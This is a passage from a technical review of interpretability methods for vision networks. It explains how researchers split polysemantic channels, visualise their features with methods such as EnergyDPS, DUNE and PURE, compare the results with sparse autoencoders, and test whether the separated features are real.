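An experiment on output neurons suggests that much of what made the generated images recognisable to CLIP came from the reference photographs and was not necessary for ResNet-50, the network under study. With clean reference photographs, CLIP recognised the intended category in 67 per cent of the generated images, close to the 69 per cent it achieved on real photographs. When the researchers corrupted some of the reference photographs, CLIP's recognition rate fell to 47 per cent at the highest level of corruption, but ResNet-50 still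 assigned 99.9 per cent of the images to the intended category.

### Drawing images at random instead of finding the best one

Activation maximisation looks for one best image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead draw images at random from a distribution that favours high activations:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation for it, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength β is zero or positive. When β is zero, the samples are ordinary natural images. When β is positive, each extra point of activation multiplies an image's relative probability by exp(β).

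Among all distributions with a given average activation, this distribution is the closest to that of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. Selecting photographs with activations above a cut-off gives a different distribution. If a channel's activation is 10 for cats and 8 for cars, raising the cut-off from 7.9 to 8.1 removes all the cars at once, whereas their share changes gradually with the formula.

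The formula also relates to activation maximisation, because an image that maximises the activation a(x) minus a penalty R(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a crude model of natural images. However, the most probable image may be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 throws is all heads, but almost every sequence thrown will contain several hundred tails.

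Suppose cats and cars are equally common among natural images, and a polysemantic channel's activation is 10 for every cat and 8 for every car. The formula then gives a ratio of cats to cars among the samples of exp(10β) / exp(8β) = exp(2β). This result is derived from the formula, and Zhou and colleagues do not report it.

| β | Cats per car | Cars as a share of cats and cars | Chance that four such images include a car |
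|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 45% | 91% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.2% | 1% |

A strong preference for high activations thus almost eliminates the weaker facet, even though it is just as common, while a weak preference produces many irrelevant images. If cats and cars each make up 1 per cent of natural images and all other images have zero activation, about 95 per cent of samples at β = 0.1 show neither. At β = 0.5, 49 per cent show cats, 18 per cent show cars and 33 per cent show neither. A moderate β would therefore suit this channel, but the user would have to try several values to find it.

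The samples also depend on how common each facet is in natural images. If cars were 7.4 times as common as cats, the two would appear equally often in the samples at β = 1. Even a large set of samples could lack a facet that is weak and rare.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds guidance from the network under study. At each step it estimates the finished image, runs this estimate through the network and computes the gradient of the activation. It then makes the usual denoising step and shifts the result in the direction that raises the activation.

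The samples follow the formula only approximately, because exact sampling would need a correction for each noise level that is generally impossible to compute. The gradient is a practical substitute. In the experiments, the researchers switched off the guidance whenever the activation exceeded a set limit. This probably reduces the advantage of a stronger facet, since activation above the limit brings no benefit.

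Other methods guide a diffusion model through its text prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that make the image generator Stable Diffusion produce a strongly activating image. This restricts the results to what a prompt can express, which may exclude a texture or shape that has no name. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one feature, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

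Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model trained without category labels. They mostly visualised the features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, rather than single channels. For 100 randomly chosen features, they compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the numerical representation of a prompt. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, between about 15 and 17.

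Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The four people's scores average 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer. Every rater scored EnergyDPS highest, but its lead varied greatly. One person gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. EnergyDPS also scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality, although a sampler trained on photographs has an advantage there.

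Single neurons did worse than transcoder features. GPT-5.4 scored the EnergyDPS images for 100 of each, giving neurons an average of 2.24 and features an average of 2.90. It scored 28 per cent of the neurons and 74 per cent of the features above 2.5.

These results fit the view that many neurons are polysemantic, but the score does not measure whether the method separates their facets. The score is higher when all four images share a concept, so two cats and two cars would score low even if the neuron responds to both, as would four meaningless textures. Zhou and colleagues describe neuron images that emphasise different object fragments, mixed cues or textures, so both accurate variety and failed visualisations may have contributed to the results.

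Sampling images at several activation levels can reveal more of what a feature responds to. For one transcoder feature, images at lower activations contained green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a clear ball. Images at higher activations consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. An image optimised for the highest activation might have shown only the ball, and a viewer could have missed the court.

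The image model also limits what the samples can show. If p(x) is zero for every image of a car, then q(x) is also zero for those images, however strongly the channel responds to cars. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces, one of the two quality measures fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other barely changed. Neither is a measure of how many features disappeared from the images, but a model of faces would be a poor choice for finding a channel's car facet.

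### What comes from the network and what from the data

The methods differ in what they take from outside the network and in which facets they can show:

| Method | Contribution of photographs or the image model | Contribution of the network under study | Facets that can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted feature visualisation | Starting colours and layout | The groups, and every change to the starting image | Those with their own group of photographs |
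| Steering in CLIP | Examples of a theme | The features through which the unit responds | Those that match a chosen theme |
| MACO | Strength of each wave | Position of each wave | Any, but possibly blended |
| VITAL | Activations to imitate in several layers | The choice of patches and the relevance of each activation | Those with their own group of patches |
| EnergyDPS | What a plausible image looks like | Which plausible images become more likely | Those the image model can draw, if not too weak or rare |

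MACO probably uses the least outside information, because its fixed magnitudes contain nothing about particular objects. It therefore shows most directly what the network responds to, but it doesn't help separate facets. Multifaceted feature visualisation does separate them, and its photographs directly influence only the starting point. VITAL and EnergyDPS use outside information to shape the image throughout, so much of the detail in a realistic ear or headlamp may come from the photographs or the diffusion model.

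A high activation does not show where an image's content came from. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second goal to EnergyDPS, that of matching the image to a prompt describing a great white shark. Across four images, the prompt-matching score rose from about 4 to 41 and the subject changed markedly, while the transcoder feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The same could happen when a researcher steers a channel towards a chosen theme, since a small part of the image may be enough to excite the channel while the theme determines the rest.

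## Splitting a channel by its incoming connections before visualising it

The methods described so far try to get several images from the whole channel. A researcher can instead divide the channel into parts that each respond to one feature and make an ordinary optimised image for each. This assumes that unrelated features reach the channel through different upstream units. In InceptionV1, for example, the car signal in the dog channels comes from a car detector in the previous layer, while the dog signal presumably comes from other channels.

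### What each upstream unit contributes

Before the ReLU, a channel's value at one position is a sum. If the filter covers only that position, each upstream unit adds its activation multiplied by one weight. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, collect these products in a contribution vector:

c = W ⊙ q

W lists the channel's incoming weights, and q lists the upstream activations. The channel's value is the sum of the entries of c plus the channel's constant.

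Suppose a channel has a constant of zero and three upstream units, which respond to cat faces, car fronts and rounded outlines. Their weights are 4, 2 and 1.

| Photograph | Upstream activations | Contributions | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 5 |
| Car | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 3 |

The two lists of activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both photographs contain a rounded outline. The contribution vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.11 because the outline contributes little to this channel's activation. Grouping photographs by contribution therefore sorts them by what activated the channel and gives little weight to the rest of the scene.

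The assumption can fail in two ways. A single feature may arrive through separate upstream units, as in InceptionV1's dog-head channel, and the method would then split that feature. The method also fails to separate cats from cars if most of the channel's input comes through an upstream unit that responds to both, because the contributions for cats and cars then look alike.

### Concept vectors

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues had earlier used activations instead of contributions in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). They studied a 2,048-channel late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each neuron, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and, for each photograph, averaged every channel's activations over all positions. They grouped the photographs by the resulting 2,048 numbers, using a distance threshold to decide which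 groups were separate, then removed outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs. The average of each remaining group, rescaled to length 1, is a concept vector, which is a direction in the layer.

Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a vector for each. Three photographs of a net-like pattern formed a third group, which was too small to keep. The optimised image for the neuron itself was not interpretable. The image for the apple vector showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the image for the sports vector showed large green areas like playing fields.

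The threshold partly determines what counts as a separate concept. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, and the method separated scuba divers from coral and other general views. With a higher threshold, the two groups merged. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously in the layer instead of forming distinct units.

Eight people, three of them experts in the field, also evaluated the results. They always picked out the photograph that belonged to a different vector, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 per cent of the time. This shows that the photographs for each vector have a common theme, though the test had only four odd-one-out questions.

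Photographs can share a theme that neuron 35 does not respond to. The vector for sports covers all 2,048 channels and reflects whatever the sports photographs have in common, which may include grass, even if grass does not affect neuron 35. Optimising an image for the vector rewards all of these shared features. A simple check would be to measure how strongly the finished image activates neuron 35.

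### Groups that are not yet units

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups a neuron's most activating photographs by the contributions the neuron receives from the previous layer. The paper studies the second-to-last layer of three versions of ResNet. For each of the 100 photographs that activate a neuron most, the method multiplies the activation of every unit in the previous layer by the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that unit. For a direct connection, this gradient is the weight, so each product is that unit's contribution. The method then uses k-means to sort the 100 contribution vectors into two or more groups and treats each group as a "virtual" neuron. It assigns a new photograph to the group whose centre is nearest to the photograph's contribution vector.

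In ResNet-50, the method separated printed letters from orcas for one neuron, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs for another. To measure the separation, the researchers cropped each photograph to the region responsible for the activation and converted the crop to a vector with CLIP. In a good grouping, vectors are close to others in the same group and far from those in other groups. Grouping by contributions did better on this measure than grouping by activations in all three networks, with two to five groups. It also came close to grouping the crops directly with DINOv2, another vision model.

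A neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon shows why comparing contributions works better than comparing activations. Some of the photographs that activate it also contain boats or aeroplanes, which change the activations in the layer, so two photographs with similar horizons can have very different activations.

However, CLIP is an imperfect standard for evaluating a split. Another neuron appears to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron responds to the same feature in both. A split that matched CLIP's groups would score well here but wrongly divide one feature into two. Grouping images by their contributions can also give misleading results. For two neurons, photographs of a single category, such as lacewings, had such similar contributions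 that they formed one group and all the other images went into the other.

Since k-means divides every neuron into groups, the number of groups is not evidence of polysemanticity. When the researchers grouped the crops by their CLIP vectors, only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons showed a large improvement, so they concluded that most neurons in the layer are fairly monosemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues, however, found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed. The two studies used different networks and different criteria, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

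A more basic limitation of PURE is that its virtual neurons can't be visualised directly with activation maximisation. A virtual neuron is a label for photographs, and the network still contains only the original neuron. Activation maximisation can therefore only increase the original neuron's activation, which cats and cars both raise. A researcher could reward an image for having contributions close to one group's centre, but that would be a new objective, and they would have to choose its weight.

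### A channel for clocks and cauliflowers

The method in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* creates real channels that a researcher can optimise. It first uses category labels to find polysemantic channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. A channel counts as relevant to a category if it supplies more than 3 per cent of the evidence for that category in at least 75 per cent of the category's training photographs. When a channel is relevant to two categories, the method averages the contribution vectors for each and treats the channel as polysemantic if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5. The researchers chose this threshold because nearly all pairs of categories below it also had very different meanings according to WordNet, a database that links related words.

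Channel 1660 is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Their cosine of 0.47 is just under the threshold, so the two categories still share a fair amount of upstream activity.

The method replaces the channel with three new ones. The first keeps all the original weights except those from upstream channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers. The second keeps all except those that matter mainly for clocks. Both keep the weights that belong to neither group, so the network subtracts a third channel, the residual, which contains only those weights. In the invented example with weights (4, 2, 1), the three channels have weights (4, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives (4, 2, 1) again, so the network's output does not change.

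The researchers visualised the original channel and the two new ones with MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the level found in natural images. The original channel's image contained cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks. The new channels' images separated these features more clearly, although the clock image still had faint cauliflower patterns. The researchers suggest that weights shared by the two new channels may be the cause.

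Photographs that the method had not used for the split gave a similar result. For clocks, the first new channel responded much like the original, while the second was mostly inactive. For cauliflowers, the roles were reversed. The researchers also measured the average response across all polysemantic channels in the layer, as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

| Photographs of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
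|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second category | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the two negative figures given in its table. The table's order is more plausible because the new channels should together produce about 100 per cent of the original activation, and these rows add up to 105 and 104. The negative values mean that the weights for one category slightly inhibit the channel when the other category is present. The matching channel exceeds 100 per cent because those inhibiting weights have been removed from it.

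These figures show that the new channels distinguish the two categories in new photographs. They are weaker evidence that each channel responds to a single feature, because the method uses the same two categories to find the original channel, divide its weights and choose how strictly to divide them. The "clock" channel might still respond to several things that clocks have in common. Because the method relies on labels, it also cannot find two textures that do not correspond to categories. It handles only two concepts at a time, though the researchers expect that repeating it would separate more.

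### Dividing each weight among the parts

DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, needs neither labels nor a residual channel. It has four steps:

1. Collect the positions in many photographs where the unit is most active.
2. Compute the contribution vector at each position, rescale it to length 1, and group the vectors.
3. Divide every incoming weight among new units, one for each group.
4. Add the new units together to recover the original one.

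The second step uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters, determines how many there are and leaves out scattered points. Each cluster's representative is the weighted average of its contribution vectors, also rescaled to length 1. In the example, if the cats are all alike and the cars are all alike, the representatives are (0.97, 0, 0.24) for cats and (0, 0.89, 0.45) for cars.

The third step considers each upstream unit separately. A part receives the whole weight if its entry in the representative, multiplied by a margin between 0 and 1, is still larger than every other part's entry. Several parts can also share a weight equally, and if no part or group is clearly ahead, all the parts share it. The cat part receives the whole weight of 4, and the car part the whole weight of 2. For rounded outlines, the entries are 0.24 and 0.45. With a margin of 0.5, the larger entry becomes 0.225, which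 is less than 0.24, so each part receives half of the weight of 1. The cat part then has the weights (4, 0, 0.5), and the car part has (0, 2, 0.5).

For the cat photograph, with activations (1, 0, 1), the first part has a value of 4.5 and the second 0.5, which add up to the original 5. For the car photograph, the values are 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to 3. The method also divides the channel's constant between the parts, so the sum is exact for every image. The network has to add the parts before it applies the ReLU. If two parts had values of 6 and −1, their sum would be 5, but applying a ReLU to each part first would make the total 6.

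Each part is an ordinary unit, so activation maximisation works on it without changes. Exciting the car unit does not increase the first part's activation. A rounded outline can still increase it a little, so an image optimised for that part may retain a trace of whatever the features have in common. Bağcı and colleagues illustrate their parts with photographs. The clearest test of such a split on optimised images is still the one with channel 1660.

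### Lossless is not the same as faithful

A split is lossless if its parts always add up to the original unit. It is faithful if each part shows something the unit responds to on real inputs and the network computes these things separately. The two properties are easy to confuse because researchers in this field also use "faithfulness" for exact reconstruction.

Any division of the weights that sums to the original is lossless:

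| Division of (4, 2, 1) | Cat photograph | Car photograph |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5) | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 |
| (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

DUNE would produce the second division with a margin of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The third also reconstructs the channel exactly, but it is useless because both of its parts respond to cats and to cars. The parts of any such division add up to the original channel, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that they are the network's features.

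Bağcı and colleagues showed this in a real network with a control experiment. They divided the weights of each unit in a DINOv2 layer at random and compared the resulting parts with DUNE's. Their coherence score takes the 100 photographs that activate a unit most and measures how similar the layer's activations are at the places where the unit responds. The original units scored 36.2, the random parts 35.7 and DUNE's parts 64.9. The improvement must come from how DUNE uses the contributions, because dividing units does not by itself make them more coherent.

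A high coherence score does not prove faithfulness either. In another variant, the researchers grouped the layer's activations and used the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored 80.1, well above DUNE, but mainly because the score compares photographs in the same space the method used to form the groups. For a second measure, the researchers predicted each unit's activation in new photographs from the one concept that best described it. The average correlation between prediction and activation was 0.34 for DUNE's parts, 0.26 for the group centres, 0.13 for the random parts and 0.10 for the original units. DUNE therefore improved on the original units by both measures, although at a correlation of 0.34, a single concept still leaves most of a part's behaviour unexplained.

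Splitting one feature in two can also raise coherence. If a neuron that responds to triangles were split into a part for windmills and a part for dogs' ears, the photographs that activate each part would be more uniform than those that activate the original neuron. To find out whether the network treats the parts as separate, a researcher would need another test, such as changing one part and observing the effect on the output.

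Norrenbrock and colleagues judge a split by whether it improves predictions. Their method, MonoQPM, records how often each upstream ReLU is on for each training photograph. It compresses this record to one number, looks for clusters, and assigns the categories that use a unit to one or more clusters. The classifier then lists possible categories for each photograph, with enough entries to include the correct one at a guaranteed rate. On ImageNet, with a rate of 88 per cent, splitting the units cut the average list to 66 per cent of its original length. After the split, a unit that detects a bird's feature no longer raises the scores of unrelated categories.

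This evidence is useful because it does not depend on whether the parts look coherent to a person or another model. But MonoQPM is not lossless, because it changes the category scores. It also uses scores the classifier has already computed to determine which concept is present. The shorter lists may therefore show mainly that the method has grouped the categories sensibly.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

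A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to represent a whole layer's activations with a new and usually much longer list of features, perhaps eight times as many as the layer has units. The encoder converts the activations into a strength for each feature, and nearly all of the strengths are zero. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features small.

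This approach fits the idea of superposition. A researcher can optimise an image for one feature as easily as for one channel. But the features belong to the layer rather than to any one channel, and the reconstruction is approximate. Researchers usually report its quality as R², the share of the variation in the activations that it captures.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several autoencoders on the last layer of DINOv2. The methods used about eight times as many features or parts as the layer has units. Accuracy here is the share of ImageNet photographs that a classifier labels correctly from the reconstructed activations.

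| Method | Coherence | Correlation with one concept | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 0.08 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% |

The matching-pursuit version had the highest coherence of the autoencoders, but it lost almost 10 per cent of the variation and 1.4 points of accuracy. The JumpReLU version reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its features were less coherent than the original units, another example of good reconstruction without interpretable parts.

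DUNE's lead depends on the judge. Three vision-language models compared pairs of units, each shown by its nine most activating photographs, and chose the more coherent one. DUNE won 67 per cent of its comparisons, ahead of every autoencoder. Semi-NMF, a simpler method that also describes the layer as a sum of directions, won 78 per cent, but its reconstruction captured only 57 per cent of the variation.

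The results were also weaker for ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network in the comparison. Coherence rose from 9.9 for the original units to 32.7 for DUNE's parts, just above the best autoencoder at 30.4. But the correlation with a single concept rose only from 0.182 to 0.185, while the best autoencoder reached 0.33. The vision-language models ranked DUNE fourth of six. The strongest evidence for DUNE comes from DINOv2, which is a vision transformer and so has no convolutional channels beyond its first step.

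Another problem with autoencoders is that retraining one from different random weights can produce different features. Bağcı and colleagues matched the features from repeated runs on DINOv2 and found an average similarity of 13 per cent for the simplest autoencoder, 87 per cent for the archetypal autoencoder, which is designed for stability, and 92 per cent for DUNE. The comparison somewhat favours DUNE because it doesn't start from random weights, so its three runs on identical data differed only through small numerical variations in the clustering. Finding the same parts using different photographs would be a harder test.

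### How many parts a unit has

HDBSCAN determines the number of groups itself, but the user's settings affect the result. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the number of positions considered and the minimum cluster size, partly to match the number of features in the autoencoders. With different settings, DUNE split the units of the same DINOv2 layer into an average of about four, eight or eleven parts. Coherence rose slightly with the number of parts, from 62.7 to 64.9 to 66.8, so these scores don't establish which number is correct.

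With the settings that gave four parts on average, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 units (88 per cent). Some of the parts may be variants of one feature, so the split units are not necessarily all polysemantic. Someone who makes an image for each part should therefore compare the images before describing them as different features.

DUNE works only on fully connected layers and on convolutions that cover a single position, which excludes the larger filters in InceptionV1. It treats every unit separately, so parts of different units may show the same feature. Many parts have weak or negative values for most images, which makes them harder to interpret than the features of an autoencoder. Processing one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, although the split network ran only slightly slower than the original.

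### Optimised images for autoencoder features

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares optimised images for raw channels and autoencoder features in the same layer of Stable Diffusion. The raw channels gave mixtures of animal parts or noise, while many of the autoencoder features gave recognisable images, such as roses, cables and waterfall foam. One feature produced a human figure at two of the three tested stages of image generation, and the photographs and paintings that activated it also contained people.

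The optimised images for the most interesting feature showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every stage and from every random start. The dataset images that activated it shared no object or texture, only a composition along the same diagonal. A viewer could easily have missed this without the optimised images.

The researchers started each optimisation from an image they had made by strengthening the feature inside Stable Diffusion. Without this, both raw channels and autoencoder features produced only noise, so some of the content might come from the starting image. This is less of a concern for the diagonal feature, because its starting images had no consistent diagonal structure. However, its activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. The raw channels also greatly exceeded their normal range, so a very high activation does not distinguish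 a clear image from a meaningless one.

The researchers attribute any difference between the two sets of images to the autoencoder, but they also tuned the settings for each set separately, which may explain some of the difference. The starting images for features used ten times the steering strength, and the two kinds of optimisation had different penalties. Such settings can change an image considerably. For one feature, stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of scale turned a muddy texture into something like a cable. The researchers also chose their examples from one layer, judged them by eye, and did not report what share of channels or features gave a clear image.

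## Testing whether the separated images show distinct features of the network

A researcher who presents images of a cat, a fox and a car as the features of one channel makes three claims: each image excites the channel, each shows something that also excites it in real photographs, and the network computes the responses separately rather than responding to one property that cats, foxes and cars share. These claims need different evidence. A meaningless texture may excite a channel even though nothing like it appears in any photograph. Images of a football and an orange may both match photographs that excite a channel, even though the channel detects only a round outline.

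### Six tests

The table sets out six tests for a channel that seems to respond to cats and to cars.

| Test | Pass | Fail | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the activation for each optimised image | Close to the single-image maximum, and at least as high as for strongly activating photographs | Well below both | Each image excites the channel |
| Search for a matching group among photographs that played no part in making the images | A group shows the same content, and that content activates the channel | No such group exists, or something else in the photographs causes the activation | The content matters on real inputs |
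| Make inputs that have only the suspected shared property | They barely activate the channel | They activate it about as strongly as cats and cars do | Separate computation |
| Compare upstream contributions | Different upstream units supply most of each response | The same units supply most of both | Separate computation |
| Remove the input for one feature | That response falls and the other hardly changes | Both fall together, or neither does | Separate computation |
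| Change the channel's activation and observe the output | Cat scores change on photographs of cats, and car scores on photographs of cars | Only one changes, or neither | Use of both features by later layers |

Separating a channel's features adds little to our understanding of the network if no later layer depends on one of them. The three claims do not cover this dependence.

The tests have no agreed thresholds. Researchers could set them by running the same tests on a channel with a single known feature, or on a network with random weights, which Cadena and colleagues used as a control. Passing every test would not show that two features are unrelated. InceptionV1's channel for dog heads would probably pass because the network computes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, even though both features are dog heads.

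### The seven arguments for curve detectors

The most complete case for any description of a channel concerns the curve detectors in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these channels detect curves, and they recommend the same arguments for testing other features:

1. Images optimised for the channels reliably show curves.
2. Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves in the expected orientation.
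3. Drawn curves activate them near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
4. When a researcher rotates a photograph, the activation of one channel falls as that of the channel for the next orientation rises.
5. The incoming weights form a readable procedure. Simpler curve detectors in a similar orientation excite the channel at each point along the curve, and those in the opposite orientation inhibit it.
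6. Later channels for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
7. A version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original.

The first two arguments correspond to the activation and real-input tests. Drawn curves and rotated photographs help rule out other properties. The incoming weights show how the network computes the response, and the later channels show that it uses the result. The hand-built version tests whether the whole explanation is good enough to reproduce the behaviour. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that such a version approximates the real channels across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

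Olah and colleagues concede that the arguments do not fully exclude a second kind of input that is rare or activates the channels only weakly. For a suspected polysemantic channel, the main question is whether such a second response exists. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore treat purity, the absence of any meaningful second function, as a separate claim. They found that the visualisations showed only curves even with a diversity term, which suggests that the channels do not respond about equally to several kinds of content.

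They also examined photographs across the whole range of activations for one channel, 3b:379. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images without a curve. The labelled groups separated clearly by activation. Because the top examples alone can mislead, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) similarly samples photographs at random from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's highest activation.

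Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly were clocks. To find out why, Cammarata and colleagues computed the contributions from the previous layer and made images of the features responsible, which showed the curves in the clocks. Someone who saw only the photographs might have taken 3b:379 for a clock detector.

Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the channel's total activation across the photographs. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and their contribution images showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. But in another channel, a remainder of 45 per cent could easily contain a second feature. Researchers testing a cat and car channel should therefore inspect the contributions for photographs that show neither cats nor cars.

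### Inputs that have only the shared property

One property can look like several, as it did in channel 4a:406 of layer mixed4a. The channel seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which did not fit a curve detector. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as detecting a tilted circle than a set of separate curves.

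Cammarata and colleagues used drawn angles to test whether the curve detectors respond to curves specifically or to any shape with lines in the right orientation. The channels responded weakly when one arm of the angle lined up with the preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole angle resembled it. Activation rose further as the researchers rounded the angle into an arc. The channels therefore prefer curves, and their weaker responses to angles are expected because angles partly resemble curves.

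Properties such as "sleek" are harder to draw, but image generators can help. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) generates images from text, edits one aspect at a time and records how a classifier's score changes. To test written descriptions of what neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond to, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) generates new images from the descriptions. For most neurons, the responses to these images fell in the extreme range of the responses to natural images, though they were predicted by a model rather than recorded. Tests on InceptionV1 don't need such predictions, because a researcher can run new images through the network directly.

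No picture can show sleekness and nothing else, so the test requires many sleek objects that have little else in common. If snakes, ferrets and polished vases all leave the channel inactive, sleekness alone does not activate it. The channel might still activate only when sleekness is combined with another property that cats and cars share.

Neuroscientists have developed a test that does not require guessing the shared property. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of neurons in monkeys that prefer bodies but also respond to some objects. The researchers described each image by its activations in a ResNet-50 and fitted a weighted sum of these activations to the neurons' responses to 475 images of a monkey. If a model fitted only to responses to bodies also predicts the responses to objects, features that occur in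 both must drive the responses. The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to overlapping features, and their visualisations highlighted parts of objects that resemble parts of a monkey's body.

Lappe and colleagues note that their visualisation method also suits artificial networks. The channel from the previous section, with weights of 4 for cat faces, 2 for car fronts and 1 for rounded outlines, illustrates what the fitting step would reveal. A model fitted to varied enough photographs of cats would learn the weights 4 and 1. Because those photographs contain no car fronts, a procedure that leaves unused weights at zero would predict an activation of 1 for the car instead of 3. The shared outline thus explains a third of the car response, and the rest comes from a separate feature.

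Studies of face cells in monkeys differ on whether a neuron responds to different categories through the same features. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that a model fitted to ordinary objects could account for face cells' preference for objects that look like faces. The cells seemed to respond to generic features such as dark holes or roundness. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, however, found that the features that best explained face cells' responses to faces and to objects were similar at first, but diverged about 100 milliseconds after an image appeared and became uncorrelated. A neuron can therefore respond to two categories through a shared property initially and through different properties later.

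### Why groups of photographs need a comparison

Matching each optimised image to a group of photographs is convincing only if the groups are real. K-means with k = 2 always returns two groups, even if the photographs vary smoothly or all show the same thing. The silhouette, a common measure of how well groups separate, does not solve this problem by itself. For each item, it compares the average distance to the rest of its own group, a, with the average distance to the nearest other group, b:

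s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An item's silhouette score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when the item is on a border between them. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 contain no groups, but k-means divides them at 0.5, and their average silhouette score is about 0.63. Taken alone, this score looks like evidence of two groups. To interpret it, a researcher needs a null, the range of scores that the same procedure gives for data without the structure in question.

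### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) combines three scores, each with its own null. Gupta and Kumar studied layer3 and layer4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using images from the smaller Tiny-ImageNet dataset. For each channel, they cropped the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them to vectors with CLIP and grouped them with k-means. They tried two to five groups and kept the number with the best silhouette score.

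The first score, S, is that silhouette. Q measures how closely the groups match the photographs' category labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. D measures how clearly CLIP matches each group to one description. It is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best matches among 1,602 written descriptions, averaged over the groups.

The null for S comes from rotating all the vectors at random, the null for Q from shuffling which patch belongs to which group, and the null for D from using unrelated or shuffled descriptions. Each null has 20 random versions. The researchers subtract the null's average from the real score, divide by the null's standard deviation, and convert the result z to a number between 0 and 1:

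σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The index is the product of the three converted scores. A score at chance level converts to 0.5, so a channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. The index comes close to 1 only when all three scores are well above chance.

To test the index, Gupta and Kumar measured how often a real channel scores higher than randomised data. A value of 0.5 would mean the index distinguishes them no better than chance.

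| Score | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| S only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| D only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

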